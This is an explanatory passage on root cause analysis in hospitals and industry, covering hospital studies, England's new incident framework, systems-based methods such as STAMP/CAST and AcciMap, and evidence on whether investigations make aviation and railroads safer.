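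### How a hospital team works

*How to perform a root cause analysis* (Charles, Hood and colleagues, 2016) recommends a team of four to six people who know the kind of work in question but had no part in the event. The team interviews everyone who may have contributed, then follows much the same steps as in the Mars Climate Orbiter example. Finally, it writes a short statement of each cause and a list of corrective actions, with a way to measure each action. Charles and colleagues expect this to take one to three months.

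VA adopted five rules for writing a statement of cause so that teams would not stop at "human error". The rules go back to a 1999 report on aircraft maintenance for the FAA.

1. Show how the cause led to the effect.
2. Describe what happened specifically, without vague or negative words.
3. Give the cause of any human error.
4. Give the cause of any breach of procedure.
5. Count a failure to act as a cause only if someone had a duty to act.

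If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, writing "The nurse was careless" breaks the second and third rules. To show what could be changed, a team could instead write that keeping two drugs with similar labels side by side in the cabinet made a nurse in a hurry more likely to pick up the wrong one.

Hospitals often did less than the guidance recommended. At the New York State hospital that Kellogg's team studied, six to eight people, led by a member of the hospital's quality office, usually met once or twice, agreed the rest by e-mail and telephone, and finished within 30 to 60 days. Their report went to two hospital committees and a state database.

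### RCA squared and the action hierarchy

In 2015 the National Patient Safety Foundation, an American charity, published new guidance that Bagian had helped lead the work on. It called the process "RCA squared", for "root cause analysis and actions", because an analysis protects people only if someone acts on it. Under the guidance, hospitals choose which events to analyse by risk as well as by the harm done, and start work within 72 hours. Each analysis should lead to at least one strong or intermediate-strength action, and hospitals should measure whether each action worked.

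The guidance uses the VA's action hierarchy, which ranks corrective actions by how little they depend on people's memory and attention. Strong actions change the equipment, the building or the process. Medium ones, such as checklists, help people but still depend on their cooperation. Weak ones, such as training and warning labels, rely on people to do the same work better.

A medication error from Hong Kong shows the difference. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) describes several patients who received drugs they were known to be allergic to. Staff had typed the allergy into a free-text box, but the hospital's software could check prescriptions only against coded entries, so it gave no warning. Some investigators recommended the medium remedy below and others recommended training; the strong remedy is an illustration.

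| Strength | Remedy | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The software accepts an allergy only from a coded list | The list being complete |
| Medium | Staff convert existing free-text entries into coded ones, so that the software can warn prescribers | Staff converting the entries correctly, and prescribers heeding the warnings |
| Weak | Managers train staff to check each patient's allergy history | Every member of staff remembering every time |

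Training would help, but if a hospital recorded 10,000 allergies a year and trained staff still used the free-text box for 1% of them, the software would fail to protect 100 patients. The strong remedy would prevent this, but a nurse who could not find a rare allergy on the list might choose the wrong entry or leave the record blank. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) call this "risk migration" in *The problem with root cause analysis*, and it is a reason to test even a strong remedy before relying on it.

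### What hospitals recommended

Kellogg and colleagues reviewed all 302 analyses that the New York hospital carried out from 2001 to 2008. Only 106 proposed any solution. The most common types of solution were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reminders of existing policy (15.2%). The paper's abstract gives the total number of solutions as 731, but its text gives 499, which fits the reported average of 4.7 per analysis.

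In the other 196 analyses, each team had to decide whether the hospital had met the "standard of care", and could close the case by finding that it had and that no action was needed. That decision is about fault, so a team that stops there may leave a removable hazard in place.

After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one analysis team blamed human error, concluded that the hospital's counting policy was "effective as written despite this occurrence", and proposed to re-emphasise it at staff meetings. Surgical teams went on leaving objects inside patients throughout the eight years, although the hospital analysed each case. The hospital clearly had not removed the hazard, but the analyses may have had some effect, since nobody knows how many objects surgeons would have left behind without them.

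In a newer and broader study, Kwok and colleagues examined 214 reports from Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes, covering October 2016 to September 2018. Two reviewers separately rated the 760 recommendations using a version of the VA's hierarchy, and a third settled disagreements. They rated 18 recommendations (2%) strong, 116 (15%) medium and 626 (82%) weak. Training and education made up 61% of all recommendations.

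The reviewers counted every proposal for further study as weak, although some of those studies may have led to something stronger. Even if all 104 had, 69% of the recommendations would still have been weak. The hospitals were also far from following RCA squared. They made only 134 strong or medium recommendations across 214 reports, so at least 80 reports contained none.

The reports listed 504 causes, and 46% concerned the behaviour of staff. The largest group, 30%, were "violations" of a policy or guideline. VA's fourth rule required a further cause for each violation. Many were not violations in the usual sense, because the reports described people who had forgotten a step or had not been aware of the situation. INSAG's first report on Chernobyl had a similar fault.

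Neither study measured how the recommendations affected patients. The hierarchy rests mostly on engineering experience and expert judgement, and Kellogg's team found no trials of the method or of the solutions it produces. "Weak" therefore means that a remedy has a poor chance of lasting, not that anyone has shown it to fail. Training is the right remedy when people lack a skill, but a poor one for a surgical team that knows how to count sponges and still miscounts.

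### Why the same events came back

Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital where a surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a cataract operation. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the room, one of them brought by an assistant, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, and added training, better documentation and a poster, but none of these measures would have kept a second lens out of the room. A year later, a different surgeon chose the wrong lens and implanted it in another patient.

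They trace such failures to eight problems, including the method's name, which suggests a single cause. Several others concern how hospitals organise the work. Hospitals usually study one event at a time and keep the lessons to themselves. A team that investigates one case of a wrong lens may blame a lapse, while someone who compares fifty cases from different hospitals may notice that manufacturers pack different lenses in similar boxes. The hospital cannot redesign the box, and the manufacturer may never hear about the event. In Hong Kong, separate teams investigated much the same allergy error and reached different remedies, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to the lack of a joint review.

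The investigators are also rarely independent. They work for the hospital, often with the people they interview, and may settle on a cause that suits everyone. Senior managers may not welcome a finding that they provided too few staff. Most hospital investigators also do this work alongside another job, unlike those in aviation and rail. Bowie, Skinner and de Wet (2013), in *Training health care professionals in root cause analysis*, surveyed 228 Scottish health workers who had taken a course in root cause analysis. For most, the course lasted a day or less, and 56% had not taken part in an investigation since.

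Follow-up is weak too. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals carry out between 45% and 70% of the actions they agree on. In Bowie's survey, 82% of respondents with experience of investigations said managers had implemented their recommendations, but half of those said "partly". *Experience feedback committees* (François, Lecoanet and colleagues, 2018) found that only 26% of 206 corrective actions at a French university hospital had a deadline. The committees had examined 91 events in depth, and only 23% of their reports covered all the types of cause that the hospital's method required.

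Fear of punishment gives investigators worse evidence. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, gave a patient the wrong drug and the patient died. She reported her mistake. Federal inspectors found many weaknesses in the hospital's systems, but a court convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide in 2022 and gave her three years' probation (Paradiso, 2022, *Rebuilding trust in just culture*). Even before the verdict, more than 45% of staff in a survey of 320 US hospitals believed their mistakes were held against them. Unlike pilots, who have some protection from the regulator's penalties when they report mistakes to NASA, nurses who report mistakes to their employers may have very little protection.

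Two Norwegian studies describe the experiences of people involved in a root cause analysis at one hospital, where a baby died unexpectedly during birth in 2021. Liepelt and colleagues interviewed the six members of the investigating team twice each. The police were investigating the same death, and one member said that this "disrupts the relationship of trust" with the staff whose help the team needed. Members also found it hard to stay neutral and to fit the work around their normal duties. In Liepelt and Kirchhoff (2025), *Hospital managers' experiences of conducting a root cause analysis*, nine managers described unclear roles and the strain of supporting grieving staff while dealing with the family and outside agencies. These problems arose even though a national guideline sets out every step, but one case cannot show how common they are.

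### Is the method at fault, or the way hospitals use it?

Defenders of root cause analysis can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that hospitals have seldom done it properly. Kwok and colleagues lean towards this view. Hong Kong's hospital authority had last run central training in 2009, and its teams relied mainly on the five whys and fishbone diagrams. Their review recommends regular training, specialists in human factors and joint analysis of similar events. Charles and colleagues go further and claim that the method reduces surgical errors when teams perform it thoroughly.

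The best evidence for root cause analysis comes from a study of 139 VA medical centres, reported by François and colleagues, which found an association between use of the method and some measures of complications after surgery. The study's design could not show that the analyses were the reason. Hospitals with better managers might both investigate more and have fewer complications. Peerally and Dixon-Woods, in *Root cause analysis gone wrong*, conclude that it "remains unclear" whether the method makes patients safer.

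Better training would probably remove some of the faults, such as calling a lapse of memory a violation, but it would do less about a team's lack of power. All of Hong Kong's public hospitals share one electronic record system, and a team that wants to change it must consult committees at several levels and wait for technical tests. This usually takes months and can take years, while the team has eight weeks to submit its report. Even a well-trained team might therefore recommend a training session, because its own department can deliver one. Better execution would also not answer critics who reject the idea of a root cause altogether.

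The argument that the problem lies in execution also has limits. Hospitals have had the method for three decades, and similar weaknesses appear in New York, Hong Kong and France. If the method works only with time, expertise and authority that hospitals rarely provide, a health service has to choose between providing them for every serious event and investigating fewer events more thoroughly.

### England investigates fewer events

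NHS England, which runs England's health service, chose to have hospitals investigate fewer events. Under its Serious Incident Framework of 2015, hospitals had to investigate every event that met the definition of a "serious incident", normally by root cause analysis and within 60 working days. NHS England tested a replacement with early adopters and published it in August 2022 as the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. Most hospitals moved to it in 2023 and 2024.

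The new framework has no category of "serious incident" that automatically leads to an investigation, and it does not require root cause analysis. Each organisation studies its own record of harm and writes a plan listing the kinds of event it will investigate in depth. For other events, it can use a quicker method, such as a structured discussion among the staff who were there, or review similar events as a group. The 60-day limit has gone, though investigators should normally finish within three months and never take more than six. They examine how the whole system of work produced the event, and may not rule on blame or on whether the harm was preventable.

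Hospitals must still investigate deaths that probably resulted from problems in care. They must also investigate "never events", which are nationally listed mistakes that existing safeguards should prevent, such as operating on the wrong part of the body or leaving objects inside patients.

This answers several of the complaints from 2017. A hospital that has already investigated ten similar falls can spend its time on preventing more. Hospitals also have more discretion over what to investigate, and they may choose badly. Staff at Davis-Besse wrongly thought they understood the boric acid on the reactor lid, and a hospital could make the same mistake about a familiar kind of fall. Families may also feel let down if the hospital decides it has nothing new to learn from their relative's case. They sometimes know things that the records leave out, but guidance on involving them is still sparse,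 according to *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients*, published in July 2026.

Research on the framework has so far dealt mainly with how organisations introduce it, and it is too early to say whether patients are safer. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a 2025 review of work on community mental health services, found that the older method, root cause analysis, was the dominant approach in over 80% of the literature. It also reports the view that the method suits suicides badly, because they are rare and have many interacting causes. In Hong Kong, the only three analyses without recommendations all concerned suicides.

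Simple comparisons over time will not answer this question. England abolished the category of "serious incident" and replaced its national reporting system at about the same time, so a fall in recorded serious incidents would show only that hospitals had stopped using the category. Never events are a better guide because hospitals counted them before and after the change. But each hospital has so few that only national figures over several years could reveal a trend.

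## Is there such a thing as a root cause, and what do systems-based methods do instead?

People outside hospitals also argue about whether root cause analysis is a bad method or just badly used. In May 2025 Vincent Theobald-Vega, a health and safety expert, told a blogger who had attacked the method that bad results came from bad practice, and recommended a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. After reading the guide, the blogger replied in Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025) that the method relies on a "fundamentally incorrect model" of how complex systems fail. If so, better training would only help people apply the wrong model more carefully. Critics have made several objections, some much stronger than others.

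### Where the search stops

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, objected that investigators choose arbitrarily where to stop looking for causes. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, he argued that finding causes after an accident depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule". He thought investigators tend to stop when they run out of information, reach a familiar kind of fault, or find something they know how to fix. The staff at Davis-Besse stopped at a familiar fault, and hospital teams that recommend training often stop at a fault they know how to fix.

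Investigators may also stop looking for causes once they reach the people closest to the accident. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes this pattern in aviation, industry, transport and medicine, where people blame failures on erratic individuals at the "sharp end" and assume the rest of the system worked as designed.

Defenders of root cause analysis can reply that a stop rule limits what an investigator finds but does not make the findings false. The pump in Ohno's machine had no strainer, whether or not anyone asked a fifth question. Every other method needs a stop rule too. The objection is therefore much stronger against the idea that each accident has a single root cause than against looking for causes, as long as investigators explain why they stopped where they did.

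### Judging with hindsight

Once investigators know how an event ended, they may judge the people involved more harshly. Robert Caplan and colleagues tested this in 1991 by asking 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which patients had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who considered the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

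*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) discusses how knowing the outcome affects whether people call an action an error. Dekker's (2017) guide to investigating human error contrasts two views. In the "old view", human error is a cause of accidents, so an investigator can stop after finding one. In the "new view", it is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system, so the investigator starts there and asks how people's tools, tasks and surroundings made their actions seem sensible.

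This bias affects the counterfactual test less than it affects judgements of conduct, because an investigator can ask whether an action made a difference without asking whether it was reasonable. The test also requires knowing the outcome. The bias does more damage when investigators claim that someone should have noticed a warning. They can partly guard against it by checking how often the same signal appeared when nothing was wrong. A drop in voltage like the one before the Adamuz derailment would mean little to a controller who saw similar drops every week on intact track. Systems-based methods do not remove the bias, since the people using them also know the outcome.

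### When nothing failed

A chain of failures poorly describes an accident in which the parts worked as designed. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson gives the example of the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. She draws on the Dutch Safety Board's investigation.

While restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, operators warmed it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. The catalyst unexpectedly reacted with the liquid, producing heat and gas. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots. Meanwhile, the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, and an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as intended, but also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded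 even though no protective device had failed.

A chain of causes can still describe part of this accident. Tests had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated them. The missing test could well be a root cause in DOE's sense, because a rule requiring new tests would also protect other plants. But that rule would not change the outlet, which could trap gas produced by some other reaction. An investigator who traced only the chemical causes might never examine the outlet's design.

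A fault tree can include a device that works as designed and use an AND gate to combine its action with the reaction. But a basic fault tree cannot represent a loop like the one in the reactor, where heat sped up the reaction and the reaction produced more heat. This objection is stronger than the first two. It shows that analysts can miss causes when they list only failures, and that some diagrams cannot show how an accident developed.

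### Finding what the method looks for

Investigators also tend to find the kinds of cause that their methods describe. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) compared eight investigation manuals by their assumptions about how accidents happen, the factors they covered and the investigation activities they described. All eight used what the researchers called "complex linear" models, in which several lines of causes lead to an accident. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organisation and information. The causes investigators found typically became specific problems to fix one by one.

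The comparison shows what the manuals encourage, but not how much the findings would have changed with a different manual. Reiman and Rollenhagen add that investigators can explain even a surprising accident in hindsight so that it fits their existing theory, and may then learn nothing about what is wrong with the theory. Other pressures affect the choice of remedy. In a follow-up, *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg (2010) points out that the organisational factors in modern accident models also affect investigations, though few people apply the models to them.

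The same objection applies to the newer methods. An article published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists Leveson's model as "pre-defined", alongside the domino and Swiss cheese models. An analyst who looks for missing controls will find some, just as users of William Johnson's tree found weak management. Investigators can reduce the problem by using two methods with different assumptions and applying the counterfactual test to the findings of both.

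### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow went further than these critics in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because they have two properties. "Interactive complexity" means parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. "Tight coupling" means one step quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to intervene.

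Perrow considered a dam tightly coupled, but simple enough for engineers to understand how it might fail. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department seldom spreads to the others. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Small failures there will sometimes combine unexpectedly, and the accident may be over before the operators work out what is happening. Three Mile Island was his leading example. He called such accidents "normal" because they are a natural result of the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

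His theory implies that some corrective actions will make matters worse. An extra safety device adds another part that can interact with the others, as the automatic outlet did at Moerdijk. There is also a conflict over who should be in charge, because operators need freedom to respond to unexpected combinations, but everyone in a tightly coupled plant must follow a central plan without delay. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power rather than keep trying to improve it.

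Other researchers doubt that major accidents are so hard to foresee. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on lessons for AI from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) accept that accidents can happen without any component failing. But they argue that the hazards behind several famous disasters, including Three Mile Island, were well known beforehand and that people did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons. In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) likewise blames many disasters on organisations that ignored earlier incidents.

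The unheeded warning from Davis-Besse supports them on this point. Perrow could answer that fixing one dangerous combination of faults would still leave many others. That may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test. A plant that runs for forty years without a serious accident would not refute it, because such accidents are supposed to be rare. The theory is more useful as a warning about certain designs than as an explanation of a particular accident.

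### From Swiss cheese to the AcciMap

James Reason, a British psychologist, kept the idea of barriers but explained why several of them could fail together. In his Swiss cheese model, each slice is a defence, each hole is a weakness in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are "active failures", such as an operator's mistake. Others are "latent conditions", such as poor training or a flawed design, which can exist for years before they matter.

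The picture is easy to remember, but it can suggest that holes appear at random. Three independent defences that each miss one hazard in ten will together miss one in a thousand. If a budget cut weakens all three so that each misses three in ten, they will together miss 27 in a thousand, even though every defence is still in place. An analyst therefore needs to find any causes the holes share, as well as the holes themselves.

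Critics also say that the model presents an accident as a simple sequence. Reason and two colleagues replied in 2006 that it describes factors from different levels coming together, and that they never meant the slices to represent an order in time (Underwood and Waterson, 2013, *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*). The three also said it was unfair to criticise the model for lacking detail, because Reason had not designed it as a method of analysis. The four levels of HFACS are one attempt to turn it into a method.

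Rasmussen's AcciMap gives investigators a more detailed diagram. They place causes on six levels and draw arrows to show how each influenced the others:

1. national government
2. regulators and industry associations
3. local government and company management
4. technical and operational management
5. physical processes and the actions of people involved
6. equipment and surroundings

Rasmussen believed that many people help create the conditions for an accident through their ordinary work. A manager saves money, a planner shortens an inspection and a worker finds a quicker routine. Each change may be reasonable by itself, but together they can use up the margin of safety, until a normal variation in someone's behaviour is enough to set off an accident. This is another reason to be wary of treating the last action before an accident as the most important.

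### STAMP and the steps of CAST

In Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), safety is a problem of control. People and machines have to keep a system within its safety constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Accidents happen when the controls do not enforce those constraints. A broken part can cause this, but so can a bad instruction or a device that works as designed in the wrong circumstances.

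The basic unit is a feedback loop. A controller, which can be a person, a computer program or a whole organisation, acts on a process and receives information about the result. To choose an action, the controller relies on a "process model", meaning its current picture of the process. If that picture is wrong, an action that seems safe can be dangerous. Four kinds of control action can be unsafe:

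- The controller does not take an action that safety requires.
- It takes an action that creates a hazard.
- It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues for too long.

At Moerdijk, the operators increased the heat when the reactor was already too hot. Leveson explains that they thought it was warming too slowly, because their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They expected alarms during a restart, and everyone believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene. Telling the operators to be more careful would not have changed any of these conditions.

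Analysts then stack these loops to form a hierarchy, with operators supervised by managers, managers by the company's directors, and the company by regulators. Instructions go down and information should come back up. Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) applies the model to an accident. Underwood and Waterson list nine steps, which need not follow this order:

1. Identify the system and the hazard.
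2. Identify the safety constraints that should have controlled the hazard.
3. Document the control structure that was supposed to enforce them.
4. Establish the events that led directly to the loss.
5. Analyse the loss in the physical system.
6. Analyse the higher levels of control.
7. Examine coordination and communication across the whole structure.
8. Examine how the system and its controls changed over time.
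9. Make recommendations.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, analysts record each controller's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the circumstances and any flaws in its process model. The aim is to shift the focus from who was to blame to why people behaved as they did.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter as a control problem

A short CAST analysis of the Mars Climate Orbiter, based on the published findings, shows what the method can add. The hazard is that the orbiter approaches Mars too low. The main safety constraint is that it must stay above the lowest altitude it can survive.

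At the top of the control structure, NASA headquarters set the policy and budget. JPL's managers decided on staff, training and procedures. Below them, the developers built the spacecraft and its ground software, and the operations team flew it. The navigators estimated the orbiter's path, and the operations team decided whether to correct it.

The orbiter also controlled itself, and its thruster firings changed the path that the navigators were trying to control. Because two controllers were acting on the spacecraft for different purposes, the navigators needed to know exactly what the onboard controller was doing.

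| Controller | Responsibility | Unsafe control action | Circumstances | Flaw in the process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Supply thruster data in the specified units | Used the wrong units | They had too little training in the specification, and nobody audited the software | They did not regard the software as critical |
| Operations team | Keep the orbiter on a safe path | Did not make a fifth course correction | It had few navigators and no tested procedure | It thought the orbiter would pass higher above Mars |
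| JPL's managers | Give the team the knowledge and support it needed | Moved few developers into operations | They were running three missions on a tight budget | They regarded orbiting Mars as routine |

Information was missing at four points in this structure:

- The navigators did not receive the true size of each push, although the orbiter was sending it to Earth.
- Tracking from Earth was a weak substitute for those figures.
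- Nobody told the navigators about the cancelled daily turn.
- The navigators discussed their doubts by e-mail, so managers had no formal report to follow up.

Most of these facts were already in the events chart or the list of barriers, so CAST mostly organises existing evidence. Analysts can easily leave missing information off an events chart because a message that nobody sends is not an event. With a control structure, they check every connection and ask what should have passed along it.

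The structure also explains a weakness in the fault tree, which first treated the late course correction as independent of finding the error. CAST shows from the start that the two are linked, because the team chose its corrections using the same mistaken estimate of the orbiter's path. However, CAST does not give a probability, so a manager choosing between two remedies may still want the fault tree.

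The analysis also leads to a recommendation beyond correcting the units, which is to automatically compare the orbiter's own figures with the thruster files. This would reveal any large disagreement, whatever caused it.

### Making the causal chain stricter

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, kept the causal chain and made the reasoning more exact. In his Why-Because Analysis, the analyst draws a graph of events and conditions, with arrows from causes to effects. Each arrow must pass the philosopher David Lewis's formal version of the counterfactual test. A is a necessary causal factor of B if, among the possible worlds where A did not happen, B also did not happen in those most like the real one. In symbols, this is ¬A □→ ¬B.

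To test whether a missing permit caused the jackhammer accident, the analyst imagines the situation most like the real one in which there was a permit. The site and crew are the same, and people still use electricity.

A second test is whether the listed causes are together enough to produce the effect. If they could all have occurred without it, the analyst has missed something. In Bell's water tank example, the stuck relief valve passes the first test but fails the second, because the tank would not have burst while the burner control worked. The analyst therefore has to keep looking for the other branch.

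*Why-Because Analysis of the Glenbrook, NSW Rail Accident* (Ladkin, 2005) applies the method to a collision near Sydney on 2 December 1999 and compares the result with an AcciMap by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins. A commuter train ran into the back of a long-distance train, killing seven people. A failed signal was showing red, and a signaller gave the commuter train's driver permission to pass it. That permission passes the first test, because the train would have waited without it. But the driver could have passed the signal slowly enough to stop in time, so the analyst also has to explain the train's speed.

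The tests make it harder to draw a causal arrow without a good argument for it, but they cannot supply missing evidence. Analysts may still disagree about what would have happened without the cause. When either of two failures would have been enough on its own to cause the outcome, as with the outdated drawings that nobody fetched, the analyst still has to group them before applying the first test. The method also gives investigators no guidance on which parts of an organisation to examine. Providing that guidance is the main purpose of an AcciMap or a CAST control structure.

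### Three methods, one derailment

Underwood and Waterson compared three methods by applying them to the same accident. On 23 February 2007, an express train derailed at a set of points near Grayrigg in north-west England, killing one passenger. The bars that held the moving rails the right distance apart had failed one after another. A local manager had agreed to combine a routine inspection with his own inspection five days before the derailment, partly because staff and access to the track were limited, but he forgot to inspect the points. The records wrongly showed that he had inspected them.

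The researchers used RAIB's report as their source. Underwood applied STAMP by following the first eight steps of CAST, and also applied a version of the Swiss cheese model developed by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). Waterson drew the AcciMap. They then checked each other's work and discussed any disagreements.

| | ATSB model | AcciMap | STAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main output | One chart of events, conditions and controls | One chart of decisions, actions and consequences | Several documents on controllers, constraints and feedback |
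| Missing feedback to managers | Not shown | Not shown | Shown |
| Reliability, in the researchers' judgement | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Time needed | About half as long as STAMP | About half as long as STAMP | About twice as long as the others |

With all three methods, the researchers looked beyond the forgotten inspection to how Network Rail managed maintenance. STAMP gave the fullest account of the control structure, but its results were the hardest to explain to people who did not know the method. Learning any of the three takes more time and money than learning a simpler technique, and the guidance for STAMP and the ATSB model contains a lot of jargon. CAST requires analysts to separate the reason for an unsafe decision from its context, which Underwood found hard to do.

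Underwood and Waterson concluded that the ATSB model suited working investigators, that STAMP might suit researchers better, and that the Swiss cheese model was still usable. They called the newer methods an "evolution, rather than a revolution". *Systemic accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) found that practitioners can be reluctant to try a new method in a live investigation, especially consultants who need to win a client's confidence.

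This comparison is useful for showing what the methods require, but it is a weak test of which one finds more causes. Neither researcher could interview witnesses or collect new evidence. RAIB's report contained nothing to put on the AcciMap's government level, and too little for the STAMP analysis to show whether risk had grown over the years. Each method also had only one analyst, so the reliability ratings are opinions rather than measurements of how often different analysts agree.

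A fairer test would hide the answer from the analysts. Leveson describes one at a fertiliser plant, though it tested methods for finding hazards in a design. One expert team had used HAZOP, an established method in which analysts look for deviations such as "no flow". Another used STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. Neither team knew about an incident that later occurred at the plant. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a requirement to close a gas supply valve, an omission that contributed to a hydrogen fire. Both teams found ordinary physical failures, but the researchers judged that HAZOP had left important gaps. The result favours STPA, but it comes from one plant, and Leveson, who developed STAMP, acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist.

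### Is the argument only about a word?

Part of the move away from "root cause" is a change of wording. Australia's accident investigators list contributing factors, and England's health service no longer requires root cause analysis. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) refers to "underlying causes and contributing factors". The change helps because readers are less likely to expect a single answer. But a team can use the term "contributing factors" and still trace a single chain of causes to a careless worker, and an analyst who uses DOE's term "root causes" can examine the whole organisation.

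Nothing in an accident marks one cause as the root, but investigators can reasonably use the term if they explain who is supposed to act and why they stopped looking for further causes. If they call something "the root cause of the accident" without explaining this, they claim more than an investigation can show.

The disagreement about practice is more serious, and which method is best depends on the system. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008), a survey for Sweden's nuclear regulator, used a version of Perrow's two properties to sort methods by the kind of system they suit. Asking "why" five times was enough for Ohno's machine, but at Moerdijk it might have led to the catalyst and missed the outlet that trapped the gas. A CAST analysis would be a waste of time on a worn pump, but it is worth taking twice as long when several controllers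 act on the same process and a mistake could destroy the plant.

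## Does investigating causes make an industry safer?

Investigators could settle some of their arguments about method if accident records showed which investigations had prevented later accidents. Commercial aviation looks like the best place to find such evidence, because specialists have examined its accidents closely for decades and flying has become far safer. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to MIT News. Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor who worked on the study behind these figures, says the risk keeps falling by about 7% a year.

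### What falling accident rates can show

A fall that large over half a century can't be luck, but many things changed at once. Manufacturers built more reliable engines, airlines trained crews in better simulators, and governments tightened their rules. Accident investigations led to some of these changes, such as the separate fatigue tests that followed the Comet crashes. Airlines would have wanted other changes anyway, because an engine that rarely fails is cheaper to run.

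Shifts in traffic between airlines can lower the average accident rate without making any airline safer. For 2025, IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 0.72 accidents per million flights among its members and 3.09 among other airlines. If each group operated half of all flights, the overall rate would be about 1.9. If the members' share grew to three-quarters and neither group's rate changed, the overall rate would fall to about 1.3.

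Changes in reporting can also distort the figures. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) notes that recorded incidents at US airlines rose substantially after the FAA introduced a computerised surveillance system in 1984. Anyone who saw only the totals might have thought flying had become more dangerous.

Figures for a single year are even less reliable. To calculate "fatality risk", IATA counts each accident as the share of people on board who died, so one that kills half of them counts as 0.5, then divides the total by the number of flights. The result nearly tripled, from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, while the rate for all accidents fell from 1.42 to 1.32. Two crashes, Air India flight 171 and an airliner's collision with a helicopter near Washington, accounted for over 77% of the deaths on board in 2025.

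The world's airlines average only about six fatal accidents a year, by IATA's count. Chance can easily add or subtract two, so longer periods are a better guide. Airlines had one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–25, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). This is good evidence that flying became safer, but it doesn't show why.

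### Airlines with varied accidents

Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing companies that work under the same rules at the same time. Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 US airlines and their 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes in the NTSB's reports into 23 categories and measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years, giving recent events more weight. Then they checked whether airlines with more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents and incidents.

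Their measure of variety was:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with one cause scores 0. An accident with two mechanical failures and one pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical failure, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

The average airline had about 4.1 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes across events was associated with about 1.7 fewer. Variety of causes within single events had a smaller effect of about 0.9. The researchers allowed for each airline's size, age and profits, the number and severity of its recent events, and the industry's growing experience.

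One executive gave the researchers an example of how variety in causes might help. A pilot at his airline had taken off without de-icing the aircraft, and a maintenance crew had forgotten to replace the drive covers on two engines. The mistakes looked unrelated until the airline examined them together and found that the pilot and the crew had both been hurrying to keep flights on time. If two pilots had skipped de-icing, managers might just have blamed them. Airlines with more varied causes had fewer pilot errors afterwards, although the researchers could not tell whether this was because managers had learned more or because pilots had.

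The study did not find this effect at the 12 largest airlines, which instead improved as the whole industry gained experience. Airlines with more events also tended to have more varied ones, so the effects of number and variety are hard to separate completely. The study also had data on the causes the NTSB recorded, but not on what each airline did about them. The results are therefore better evidence for the value of comparing accidents than for the value of investigating each one more deeply.

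Repetition helped when events had a single cause. An airline that had already had several such events of one type later had fewer of that type. The researchers found no such effect when events had several causes. This fits the view that a simple method is enough for a simple fault.

### Railroads and rockets

*Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (Dahlin and Baum, 2007) analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was close to its target, it learned relatively more from its own experience. When the rate was further from the target, it learned less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. Dahlin and Baum suggest that managers make small adjustments when results are near their target and search more widely for solutions when they are not.

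*My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025), a later study of the industry over the same years, found that railroads learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own. Lessons from those accidents reached them through regulation and outside agencies' recommendations. Railroads also learned more from the recommendations than from the agencies' analyses. This is the clearest support so far for having someone outside the company investigate, and it fits what happened before Three Mile Island, when nobody passed on the lesson from Davis-Besse.

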